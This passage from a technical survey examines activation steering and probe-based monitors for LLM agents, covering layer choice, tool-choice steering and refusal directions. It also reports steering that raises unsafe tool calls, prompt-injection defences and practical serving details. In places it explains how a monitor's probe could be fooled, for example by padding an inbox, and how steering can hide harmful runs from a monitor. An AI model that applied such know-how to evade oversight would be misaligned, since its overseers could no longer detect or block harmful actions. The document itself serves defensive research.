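The best states came from the last prompt token, just before the model started to answer. The weakest vectors came from running the model on answers that showed the behaviour, without the prompt. These scores use the best layer and strength found for each option, so they are higher than they would be with settings fixed in advance. The last prompt token still beat the answer-only average when the settings were chosen on separate validation questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, averaging over prompt and answer did slightly better (0.527 against 0.506).

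In simpler tasks, preparing a behaviour is separate from having shown it. A model asked for the opposite of "big" has finished the task once it writes "small". Ye and colleagues found that vectors from states before the answer steered models far better on such tasks than vectors from text that included the answer. A style, by contrast, continues through the reply, so at each token the model is both showing the style and preparing to continue it. This may be why averaging over a reply works well for character traits.

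Starting a tool call resembles the one-word task because the model names the tool once. This similarity suggests collecting states just before the call, although Ye and colleagues did not test agents.

These states also reflect the user's question and the formatting. To remove this content, Ye and colleagues subtracted the state for the same final question without the earlier text that asked for the behaviour. For vectors built by averaging in Gemma-2-9B, this raised success from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples to 0.863. The closest equivalent for the email agent would be to subtract the state for the same inbox without the planted instruction, but that would isolate the effect of seeing the instruction rather than of committing to follow it.

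### Narrowing the search

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested whether a cheap measurement could replace most of the search over layers. They place each training state on the line between the two group averages, with one average at −1 and the other at +1. If s is the typical spread within the groups (the square root of their average variance), the separation between the groups is

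d′ = 2/s

If the means of two groups of hidden states are 2 units apart, a spread of 0.5 within each group gives a d′ of 4. A spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1, and the groups overlap heavily. The researcher can calculate d′ from the states already collected, without running the model again.

One study tested steering for five behaviours on three models, using multiple-choice questions. A full search of 22 layers at five steering strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour and model. Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the improvement available at the best layer. Using only the top layer achieved 83%. When the models wrote free text, the top three layers achieved a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the hidden states came from.

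Some failures are not visible in these medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.80. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a slightly worse score than not steering. Each score comes from only 50 test questions, so gaps of a few points may be noise. Researchers can use d′ to shortlist layers, but they still have to steer the model to choose among them.

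Billa offers a different measure, which needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer and checks whether the correct next token ranks first. In the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, the correct token never ranked first before layer 16 for any of five kinds of question, and the rate at which it did rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed a similar pattern. For questions about sequences, such as the days of the week, steering at layer 13 had no useful effect, while steering at layer 24 worked well relative to how much it disturbed unrelated prompts.

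The middle layer is therefore not always a safe default for steering. But Billa's measure works only when the answer is a single known token, and steering counted as successful if it raised that token's probability. A vector added near the output can raise it directly, without changing how the model reaches its answer. In a small Llama model, steering from the middle layer could change refusal, which is a broader behaviour.

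Researchers also have to decide how many layers to steer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer, chosen because probes were accurate there, produced a change that faded within a few layers and did not alter the model's behaviour. When a range of layers was steered instead, the change lasted until the output. *Selective Steering* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a set of layers and found that steering worked best at the layers where the two groups lay on opposite sides of zero along the chosen direction. Steering the late half of the model was moderately effective but inconsistent.

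Layers from the middle of the model to about three quarters of the way through are a reasonable first choice for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found the best steering layer between 48% and 74% of the model's depth in three multimodal models.

### Steering the choice of tool

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered the choice between tools. For each tool, they averaged the states at the last prompt token over two or three requests that needed it. To move the model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added 0.7 times the difference to the state at the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything.

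The main test used 15 tools, which gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of starting tool and target tool. Steering at the last layer made eight models name the target tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

Steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the reply, because no later layer remains to pass the change to other tokens. Four of the 15 tools had names that began with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. A vector could make the model write "get", but the model then completed the name as if no one had steered it. Steering could therefore never switch the model between two of these four tools, which rules out 12 ordered pairs. From each of the other 11 tools, it could switch the model to at most one of the four, which rules out another 33. At most 165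 of the 210 pairs could succeed, and steering succeeded on 161 to 163 of them in the three strongest models.

To test whether the vector affects the choice of tool or only the first word, Wu and colleagues compared it at each layer with a second vector that only raises the score of the target tool's name. They used three models and renamed the tools so that each name started differently. The tool vector switched more calls at middle layers, but near the last layer the second vector switched at least as many.

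Wu and colleagues then removed the part of the tool vector that pointed in the direction that raises the score of the tool's name, and rescaled the rest to the original length. At each model's best middle layer, 92% to 100% of the switches remained, but at the last layer, at most two of 210 did. The middle-layer states therefore contain information about the choice of tool beyond a preference for the first word of its name. They picked the best middle layer using the same requests on which they reported the result, but its advantage held in a repeat test with different requests.

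The steering tests were important because an accurate reading of the hidden state might have reflected only the topic of the user's request. A text classifier given only the request identified the right tool about as well as a reading of the hidden state did.

#### Refusal with and without tools

A steering direction built from ordinary chat may not work well for an agent. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models several versions of harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in plain conversation. It refused 40% when the prompt listed the relevant tools but told it to answer in prose, and 10% when the prompt told it to use the tools.

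The models still represented harm in their hidden states. At the token before the reply, a direction computed from harmful and benign chat requests also separated harmful from benign requests in the tool version, with an AUROC between 0.758 and 0.913. But the harm directions for chat and tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, while two directions computed from separate halves of the data for one setting had a similarity of at least 0.94.

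Rodríguez and colleagues also removed refusal directions from the states in increasing amounts. They took the directions from the deepest layer they had probed and removed them starting at a preset layer. Refusals broke down with less removal in the tool version than in chat. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because a direction may affect one setting more precisely than the other. Still, researchers steering an agent should build the vector from runs with the tools present and test its strength under the same conditions.

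Steering can protect an agent without making it refuse more often. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* steered Qwen3-8B against malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Steering with a difference of averages often worked by making the attack less prominent in the model's processing, so the model did not need to refuse.

### Using one layer for both reading and steering

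Some recent systems choose a layer by probe accuracy, as Li, Patel and colleagues chose attention heads, and then both read and steer at that layer. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that type commands into a computer. At each step, a probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the agent writes its next command. If the probe flags the step, the system changes the states of all the input tokens at the same layer.

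One steering study trained a probe at every layer and steered at one of the layers with the highest accuracy on held-out tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, at 99.15%. Four layers of Qwen2.5-7B tied at 97.46%, so probe accuracy alone did not determine which one to steer. The reported accuracies are slightly optimistic because the study used the same held-out tasks to compare the layers and to score the probes.

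Luo and colleagues used a simpler steering vector than a difference of averages. They set it to 1 at the ten entries of the hidden state to which the probe gave the most weight in telling harmful from harmless steps, and to 0 everywhere else. A language model then graded the commands produced at different steering strengths, with a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on usefulness, and the system used the strength with the best total.

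| Model | Harmful steps, unsteered | Harmful steps, steered | Broken text, unsteered | Broken text, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 16.7% | 2.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |

Steering prevented most harmful steps, but it also made the models repeat themselves or stop mid-sentence much more often. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from agents that could no longer write a working command. The samples were small, and the Gemma percentages are consistent with as few as 14 cases.

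Two further tests suggest that the vector affects the model's choices. Reversing it turned all 16 refusals by Llama into harmful actions, with broken text in only about 6% of cases. In the second test, the user's task was harmless and the malicious instruction came from the computer's output. Steering at the step where the instruction arrived cut the attacks' success from 86.7% to 6.7% without breaking the text. However, the probe did not reliably detect these attacks, so the system could not tell when to steer.

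In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) also chose layers by probe accuracy, for chat models that stream their replies. They trained probes on the last token of harmful and safe replies and picked layer 20 for Qwen3-8B, 14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 34 for InternLM3-8B, where accuracy was between 83% and 86%. When they repeated the comparison for Qwen and Llama with longer replies and three random seeds, accuracy at the chosen layers was within 0.25 percentage points of the best, so several layers would have worked about equally well.

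TRACE sorts the states at this layer into 800 recurring patterns. During training, the patterns are used to predict the state four layers later, which encourages them to keep information the model will use. TRACE uses the later layer only for this training and intervenes at the layer it reads. It changes a generated token's state only if the state matches a pattern associated with harmful replies, rotating it along the direction from that pattern's average to the average of the nearest harmless pattern.

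Garg and colleagues chose the layer by reading hidden states, but chose the steering strength by its effect on the model's replies. They raised the strength above the default only if doing so reduced harmful replies and kept repetition, unlikely wording and the number of changed tokens within fixed limits. Still, three of the six combinations of model and dataset fell outside one of these limits.

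Choosing which tokens to change made a large difference to how many safe replies became refusals. In one test on Qwen3-8B, TRACE reduced harmful replies from 87.3% to 30.6%, while refusals among the originally safe replies rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. Adding a refusal direction instead, by the method of Arditi and colleagues, eliminated harmful replies, so it would look better in a study that measured only those, but it raised refusals among the originally safe replies from 24.9% to 96.5%.

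The table lists the choices made in the main studies.

| Study | Layer | States read | States changed | Criterion for choosing the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Patel and colleagues | Selected attention heads in several layers | Last token of a question and answer | Each generated token | Probe accuracy |
| Rimsky and colleagues | A middle layer | Letter of the answer | All tokens after the user's prompt | Effect on behaviour |
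| Arditi and colleagues | Varies by model; never in the last fifth | A formatting token after the instruction | All tokens, at one layer to add and at every layer to remove | Effect on refusal, with little change on harmless requests |
| Chen and colleagues | One for each trait | Average over the reply | Each generated token | Effect on the trait |
| Wu and colleagues | Last layer in the main test; middle layers in a comparison | Last prompt token | The same token, once | Last layer preset; middle layer by advantage over raising the name's score |
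| Rodríguez and colleagues | Deepest probed layer to read; a preset layer onwards to change | Last token before the reply | States from the preset layer onwards | Preset |
| Luo and colleagues | 12 in Llama-3.1-8B; 14 in Gemma-2-9B; one of 13, 14, 15 and 17 in Qwen2.5-7B | Last token before each command | All input tokens at the same layer | Probe accuracy |
| Garg and colleagues | 20 in Qwen3-8B; 14 in Llama-3.1-8B; 34 in InternLM3-8B | Each token of the reply | Generated tokens that match a harmful pattern, at the same layer | Probe accuracy |

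## Why the best state to read can differ from the best state to change

Monitoring requires a hidden state that separates runs that will end in a harmful action from runs that won't, while steering requires one whose change alters the action. A probe can use any pattern that accompanies harm, even one the later layers don't use, but a steering vector works only through its effect on those layers. The best directions, layers and tokens for monitoring can therefore differ from the best ones for steering.

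### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first rises when the email agent is about to forward the invoices, but it also rises whenever the conversation is mostly about email. The second reflects only how much of the conversation is about email. The average state is (0, 0) for harmless runs and (1, 0) for harmful ones. Within each group, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9.

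The difference between the averages is (1, 0), so a score along this direction is just the first number. The AUROC is

Φ(gap between averages / (√2 × spread within a group)) = Φ(1/√2) = 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

A better score subtracts most of the second number: s = x₁ − 0.9x₂. The gap between the averages is still 1, because the second number has the same average in both groups. But the subtraction cancels most of the variation that comes from the topic, and the variance falls to

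1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The spread is then 0.44 and the AUROC is 0.95. No other weighting does better, and a logistic probe with enough data would find this one. In general, the best weights for groups like these are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix.

Now suppose the later layers use only the first number to decide whether to forward the invoices. A push of length 1 has these effects:

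| Direction | AUROC | Change in the first number | Change in the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.76 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | +0.74 | −0.67 |

The direction that is better for reading is less effective for steering, because steering along it partly changes a number that has no evident reason to affect the action. Lowering the second number by 1.1 and leaving the first alone would raise the probe's score by 1, the whole gap between the groups, without making the agent any more likely to forward the invoices.

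The example assumes that the first number causes the action. The averages can't establish this, since the first number could instead be a by-product of the decision. Researchers have to steer the model to find out.

Bajwa and Poesio found the pattern in this example for two of their three behaviours. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic probes were best at detecting the behaviour in unfamiliar data, but the difference between averages was best for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a difference between averages was best for detection and the weights of an attention probe were best for steering. The replies in the sycophancy data differed mainly in the word that gave the answer, and the best direction for detection came from the last token of the reply, shortly after that word. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with that direction, so the reversal may come from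 the data and the choice of tokens.

Their ranking of steering directions also depends on how success is measured. They mainly steered the states over a finished transcript and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, steering along the difference between averages moved the answer by up to 1.34 times the normal gap between the two kinds of transcript, compared with 0.32 for the logistic direction. Steering affected the model's behaviour much less than its classifications. When the steered model wrote its own replies, a judge's rating of the behaviour rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

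### Steering harmful tool calls in *PRISM*

Bonás and colleagues compared directions for reading and steering in models that call tools. With z(x) as the fraction of sampled responses to a harmful request x that contained an unsafe call, and A(x) as the state at the last input token, the steering direction is

d ∝ sum over languages of the average of (z(x) − z̄)·A(x)

where z̄ is the average fraction in that language. If z̄ is 0.25, a request that led to two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of 0.25, and one that led to none gets −0.25. If every fraction were 0 or 1, each language would simply contribute a multiple of the difference between the two groups' averages. The formula makes no correction for correlations, so d corresponds to (1, 0) in the worked example.

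They steered at the layer where their probe had predicted unsafe calls best, changing the state of every token in the prompt and the response:

h ← h + a·σ·d

Here d has length 1 and σ is the typical spread of the states along d, so a = 4 moves a state by four times that spread.

To choose *a*, they tried six sizes from 0.25 to 8, with both signs, on 17 separate scenarios. They rejected any value that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks, or raised the rate of malformed, truncated or repetitive output, by more than five percentage points. From the rest, they kept the smallest value whose effect was within one standard error of the best. They measured this effect by counting valid calls that changed something, and judged harm only in the final test.

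The final test had 800 responses per condition. The prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests when the aim was to increase unsafe calls, and left this instruction out when the aim was to reduce them. For the three larger models in the table, Bonás and colleagues transferred the direction from the smaller model of the same family, using a linear map fitted to the states of both models on 1,024 benign inputs.

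| Model | Strength, increasing | Unsafe calls | Strength, reducing | Unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 0% → 77% | none | – |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 | 3% → 9% | −0.25 | 21% → 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 54% → 73% | −4 | 70% → 43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 0% → 76% | none | – |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 1% → 4% | −1 | 19% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4 | 4% → 32% | −4 | 48% → 13% |

The Qwen models have no reducing strength because they made no relevant calls in the scenarios used to choose it. Their large increases came at the highest strength tested, eight times the normal spread. A push that large probably produces states the model never reaches by itself, so these results show what effect the direction can have, but not how much it matters in normal use.

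The effects carried over to tasks where the tools actually ran. Bonás and colleagues tested the three smaller models with the same settings on 400 tasks in simulated environments and counted a run as unsafe only if a harmful action succeeded. Steering toward unsafe actions raised the share of unsafe runs from 28.5% to 67.5% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 33% to 50% in Ministral-3-8B. Steering away from them lowered the share from 60% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. The increase for Llama and the reduction for Ministral were too small to distinguish from zero.

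On 914 ordinary tasks that required a tool, the interventions in the table changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +0.9 points.

#### Random, probe and permuted-label directions

Bonás and colleagues also pushed the states by the same distance along other directions. The table shows the change in unsafe calls, in percentage points, when the aim was to increase them. The permuted-label direction uses the same formula as d, but with the labels shuffled between families of scenarios. The any-call direction replaces the fraction of unsafe responses in that formula with the fraction of responses that contained any tool call.

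| Model | *PRISM* direction | Probe | Permuted labels | Any call | Three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +76.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +72.5 | 0.0 to +0.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +6.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +6.6 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +19.7 | −9.9 | −27.5 | +22.2 | −15.2 to −10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +19.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +8.0 | 0.0 to +0.1 |
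| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.5 | +5.8 | +46.5 | +41.4 | −0.5 to +0.3 |

The probe column is the most direct evidence that a direction can be good for reading but poor for steering. In Ministral-3-8B, the probe predicted unsafe calls with a balanced accuracy of 85%, yet pushing the hidden state along the probe's weights barely changed how often unsafe calls occurred. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push made unsafe calls rarer instead of more common, and random pushes had a similar effect.

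The probe's weights may have been noisy as well as trained for a different goal. The training data covered 35 scenarios in five languages, so there were at most 175 distinct states for fitting thousands of weights. Bonás and colleagues also didn't choose a separate strength for the probe direction, so a larger change along it might have had a greater effect.

The permuted-label result for Llama-3.1-70B is harder to explain. The direction fitted to shuffled labels increased unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the transferred direction, even though shuffling should destroy the link between the direction and unsafe calls. A direction fitted to the 70B model's own correct labels gave an increase of 45.8 points at the same strength, so correct labels had no advantage over shuffled ones. The states may vary strongly along a direction that affects tool calls, and this shuffle may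 have happened to pick it up. Each model had only one shuffle, and the result was the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B. When the aim was to reduce unsafe calls in the 70B model, the shuffled-label direction reduced them by only 17.6 points, compared with 35.2 for the transferred direction.

The any-call column suggests that the *PRISM* direction mostly controls whether a model responds to a harmful request by calling a tool. In the three smaller models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994. Nearly every tool call on these requests was harmful, so the labels could not separate calling a tool from calling it harmfully. However, the direction does not control tool use in general. With the reducing push, Llama-3.1-8B still made a call in 903 of the 914 ordinary tasks, compared with 911 without it.

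#### Disagreement between judges

The language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 judged which calls were harmful, and they disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses from Llama-3.1-70B that contained a possible unsafe call. Unsafe calls fell by 38.6 percentage points by Claude's labels and 12.4 by Grok's. Most of this difference arises because Claude labeled more calls harmful before the reduction. Its count fell from 429 to 120 (72%), while Grok's fell from 146 to 47 (68%). The proportional reduction is therefore more reliable than the reduction in percentage points, although no human checked the labels.

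Bonás and colleagues steered only at the layer their probe had selected, and they caution that this layer "need not be the layer where an intervention is most effective". Comparing the effects of steering at different layers could have revealed stronger interventions, or similar ones that needed a smaller change to the hidden state.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

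The gap between reading and steering also appears in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to detect text containing a concept and steer the model to write about it. A judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

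| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| One direction trained for both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detected concepts equally well, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. All three read and steered at the same layers, so the difference comes from the directions, not the choice of layer. Detection was fairly easy here, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

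A sparse autoencoder computes a set of numbers, called features, from a hidden state. Each feature has one direction for reading it from the state and another for writing it back. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best ones for steering it.

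*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. Input features respond to a concept in the text, and output features make the model write about it. To tell the two apart, the paper lists the 20 tokens that a feature's writing direction favours most and uses them to compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") raises the rank and probability of the listed tokens.

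One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Few features scored high on both measures. Input features were common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this improvement is expected, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature promotes those tokens.

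The *AxBench* concepts provide a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores. The gain over their own unfiltered results was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Filtering also removes concepts whose features have low output scores, so these averages cover an easier set. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later partial rebuttal of *AxBench*, used labelled data to select and label features and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning.

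A probe can predict an agent's trait well even when steering along the probe's direction doesn't change the intended behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) fitted one probe to a model's eagerness to use tools and another to its attitude to risk. Both probes read the same layer and predicted their traits about equally well, but only steering along the tool-use direction changed the intended behaviour.

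### What determines the effect of a push

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for the effect of a small push along a direction. If q is the total probability of the next tokens that express a concept, then

change in q ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's scores for possible next tokens relative to one another. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and whether each token belongs to the concept, so it is negative if the push favours tokens outside the concept. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but only 0.01 when q is one in 10,000, so a small push is unlikely to make the model write a word that it was very unlikely to write before.

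In tests on 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. A probe's accuracy measures none of these factors. The model's output was sensitive to only a small part of the space of hidden states, equivalent to 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Directions calculated as differences between averages had 26% more capacity than probe directions.

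The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed direction can therefore be useful for detecting a concept in many texts but unreliable for promoting it.

The formula also helps explain why the best token to change may come before the best token to read. Shafran and Geva tried to make the model answer "green" after the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but a push at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, was much better aligned (0.88 compared with 0.14). Its predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times that of a push at the last token.

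### Different layers for reading and steering

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* compared the best layers directly, using emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. Layers count from zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

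In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the measured probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* emphasises a 26-fold gap, but that compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Between single layers, the gap is about sevenfold, and the 95% interval for the layer 18 effect just includes zero.

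The paper's explanation is that layer 27 comes too late. The word for the target emotion typically entered the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23, so the choice was mostly made by then. This cannot apply to MiniCPM, whose best layer for reading came before its best layer for steering. MiniCPM also barely responded to steering at four layers, so its best steering layer may be partly noise. Even in the other two models, a late layer can sometimes be useful. In the tool-choice study described earlier, intervening at the last layer could switch tools because it only had to change the first token of the tool's name.

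Bajwa and Poesio found that steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high-stakes situations, about ten layers before the best reading layers. For deception, it worked best at layers 11 to 15, which include the best reading layer, 12. They chose the steering layers based on the model's answers about transcripts, so other layers might work better for changing what the model does.

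### When one direction serves both purposes

Reading and steering don't always conflict. In the two-number example, if the numbers were uncorrelated, (1, 0) would be the best direction for both. Researchers can also train a direction for both. In *AxBench*, the direction trained this way had the highest detection score of any method at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an AUROC of 0.966, and its steering score there was almost twice that of the difference between averages.

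Shafran and Geva improved a probe's steering by restricting its weights to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. Steering scores rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. These experiments, like those in *AxBench*, concern what a model writes about, and nobody has yet repeated them with harmful tool calls.

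Evidence that a direction affects the action can also make a monitor more credible. If pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction makes the email agent forward invoices it would otherwise have ignored, the probe is probably not just detecting the length of the inbox. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that both a probe and the model use from those that only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Removing probe-only features changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour.

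A monitor that relies on probe-only features may be easier to fool. In the two-number example, an attacker who pads the inbox with ordinary talk about email might raise the second number by 1.1, which would lower the more accurate probe's score by the whole gap between the groups without affecting the action. To lower a score based only on the first number, the attacker would have to make the action less likely. A designer who expects attackers to adapt might therefore choose a direction that affects behaviour, even if its AUROC is lower. This argument is weaker in a real model, where several directions can lead to the same action.

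A monitor can still be useful if its probe fails a steering test. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found that pushing a hidden state along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing the whole state with one from another example changed the model's answers. The model was using information in that state, though not along the probe's direction. A monitor can also work well with a signal that has no effect on the action, as long as the signal continues to occur with the action.

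### Practical differences

A monitor's false alarm affects one step, while a steering vector that is always on changes every step, including harmless ones. When Bonás and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer unsafe calls, the steering also corrected 12 of the 914 ordinary tool tasks and broke 35 that the model had got right without it. Unsafe calls still appeared in 43% of responses to harmful requests, so the steering could not have replaced a monitor.

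A monitor compares its scores with a fixed threshold, so a given score needs to mean the same thing in every session. Steering needs no threshold if it applies to every step, but the length of the vector matters, and multiplying it by ten could turn the reply into nonsense. The scale of a probe's scores doesn't matter in this way, because multiplying both the scores and the threshold by ten leaves every decision unchanged.

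Steering can also invalidate the monitor. Suppose the more accurate probe from the two-number example has a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the groups, and so catches 87% of harmful runs. If the operator steers the agent by subtracting (1, 0) from every state, every run's score falls by 1, and the probe flags only 13% of the runs that would have been harmful without steering. Missing the rest would be harmless if steering had prevented the action in all of them. But if later layers partly undo the subtraction, the agent may still forward the invoices while its score is low.

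The operator can avoid this by reading a layer before the one they steer, since the states there change only if the model writes different text. That is difficult when the best reading layer comes after the best steering layer, as it did for two of the behaviours Bajwa and Poesio studied. The operator can instead collect new runs with steering on, label them by what the agent did, and use them to retrain the probe and reset its threshold.

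## From a score to a blocked action

A probe that does well on saved hidden states still has to run on live traffic, where some of those states are harder to use. The serving software must expose the chosen layer, the score must arrive before the tool runs, and the threshold must keep false alarms tolerable when nearly every session is harmless.

### Capturing the state

Operators usually run a model inside serving software, such as vLLM or SGLang, that handles many users at once. At each step, the software stacks tokens from different requests into one table, with a row for each token, and passes the table through the model's layers. The same row might hold a token from the email agent at one step and from another user's prompt at the next. The monitor must therefore match each row to its request and token position at every step, or it may block one user because of another's text.

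In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) describes an open-source library that does this matching for vLLM. The operator writes a short file naming the layers, the token positions (such as the last prompt token or every generated token) and the probe that receives each state.

Code can read from the right layer and still get the wrong vector. For Llama-type models, vLLM postpones the last addition in each layer, so the layer returns the output of its feed-forward network and the residual stream without that output as two separate tables. If the code takes only the first table, the probe receives a different kind of input from the one it was trained on, but it still returns a score, with no error message. Khatri's library adds the two tables. Its release test checks that the sum matches the states from Hugging Face Transformers, a library common in research, to within one part in a thousand. Any team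 that trains a probe in one program and runs it in another needs a similar test.

Features that speed up serving can also prevent a monitor from reading hidden states. vLLM can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, but the replay skips the code that Khatri's library attaches to each layer. The library therefore requires this feature to be switched off.

Serving software also avoids processing the same text twice, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. It normally keeps the numbers that attention needs from those tokens and discards the residual stream. When the email agent starts a new turn, the software may not recompute the hidden states over the inbox, so a monitor that needs them must already have saved its own scores or memory. Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe with this kind of cache on and allowed up to 64 gigabytes for the probe's stored states.

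### Scoring before the tool runs

Khatri distinguishes two ways to run a probe. An inline probe runs as part of generation, so it can stop a request, but the model has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the states through a queue, so it need not delay the reply, but its score may arrive after the tool has run.

A slow asynchronous probe can also miss states. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per state, about twice as long as the small test model took to generate a token. The probe missed about half the states when the queue could discard them, and generation slowed from 21.3 to 9.9 tokens a second when it couldn't. A monitor that blocks actions shouldn't discard states, because one of them might come from the token that completes the attacker's address.

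An inline probe needs a rule for what happens if it crashes or takes too long. The system can fail open, which lets the agent continue, or fail closed, which stops it. Failing open may be acceptable when the agent is only reading a calendar, but failing closed is safer when it is about to send invoices to an outside address. In vLLM, waiting for one inline probe holds up every request in the same batch, so the time limit has to be short.

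Stopping the model also takes time. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model usually writes at least one more token after an alarm. If that token completes a tool call and the agent's software runs the call immediately, the alarm comes too late to block it.

### Holding back the output

The agent's software can prevent this by holding each complete tool call until the score for its last token arrives. A half-written call has no effect, so one check at the end is enough to stop the action. But each word of text shown to a user may do harm as soon as it appears, so the software has to hold back every token until its score arrives, as Alfano and colleagues did in their serving tests.

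A monitor that waits for the last token can use every position in the call, including the end of the arguments. Earlier alarms are still useful because they let a slower check start while the model is writing.

In the replay of Gray Swan's recorded attacks on Beam, monitoring the output as well added only a little protection. Alarms before the answer began would have cut the attacks' success rate to 0.72%, and including alarms during the answer would have cut it to 0.56%. The gain might be larger for an agent that receives an innocent request and only later decides to follow a planted instruction.

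### What monitoring costs

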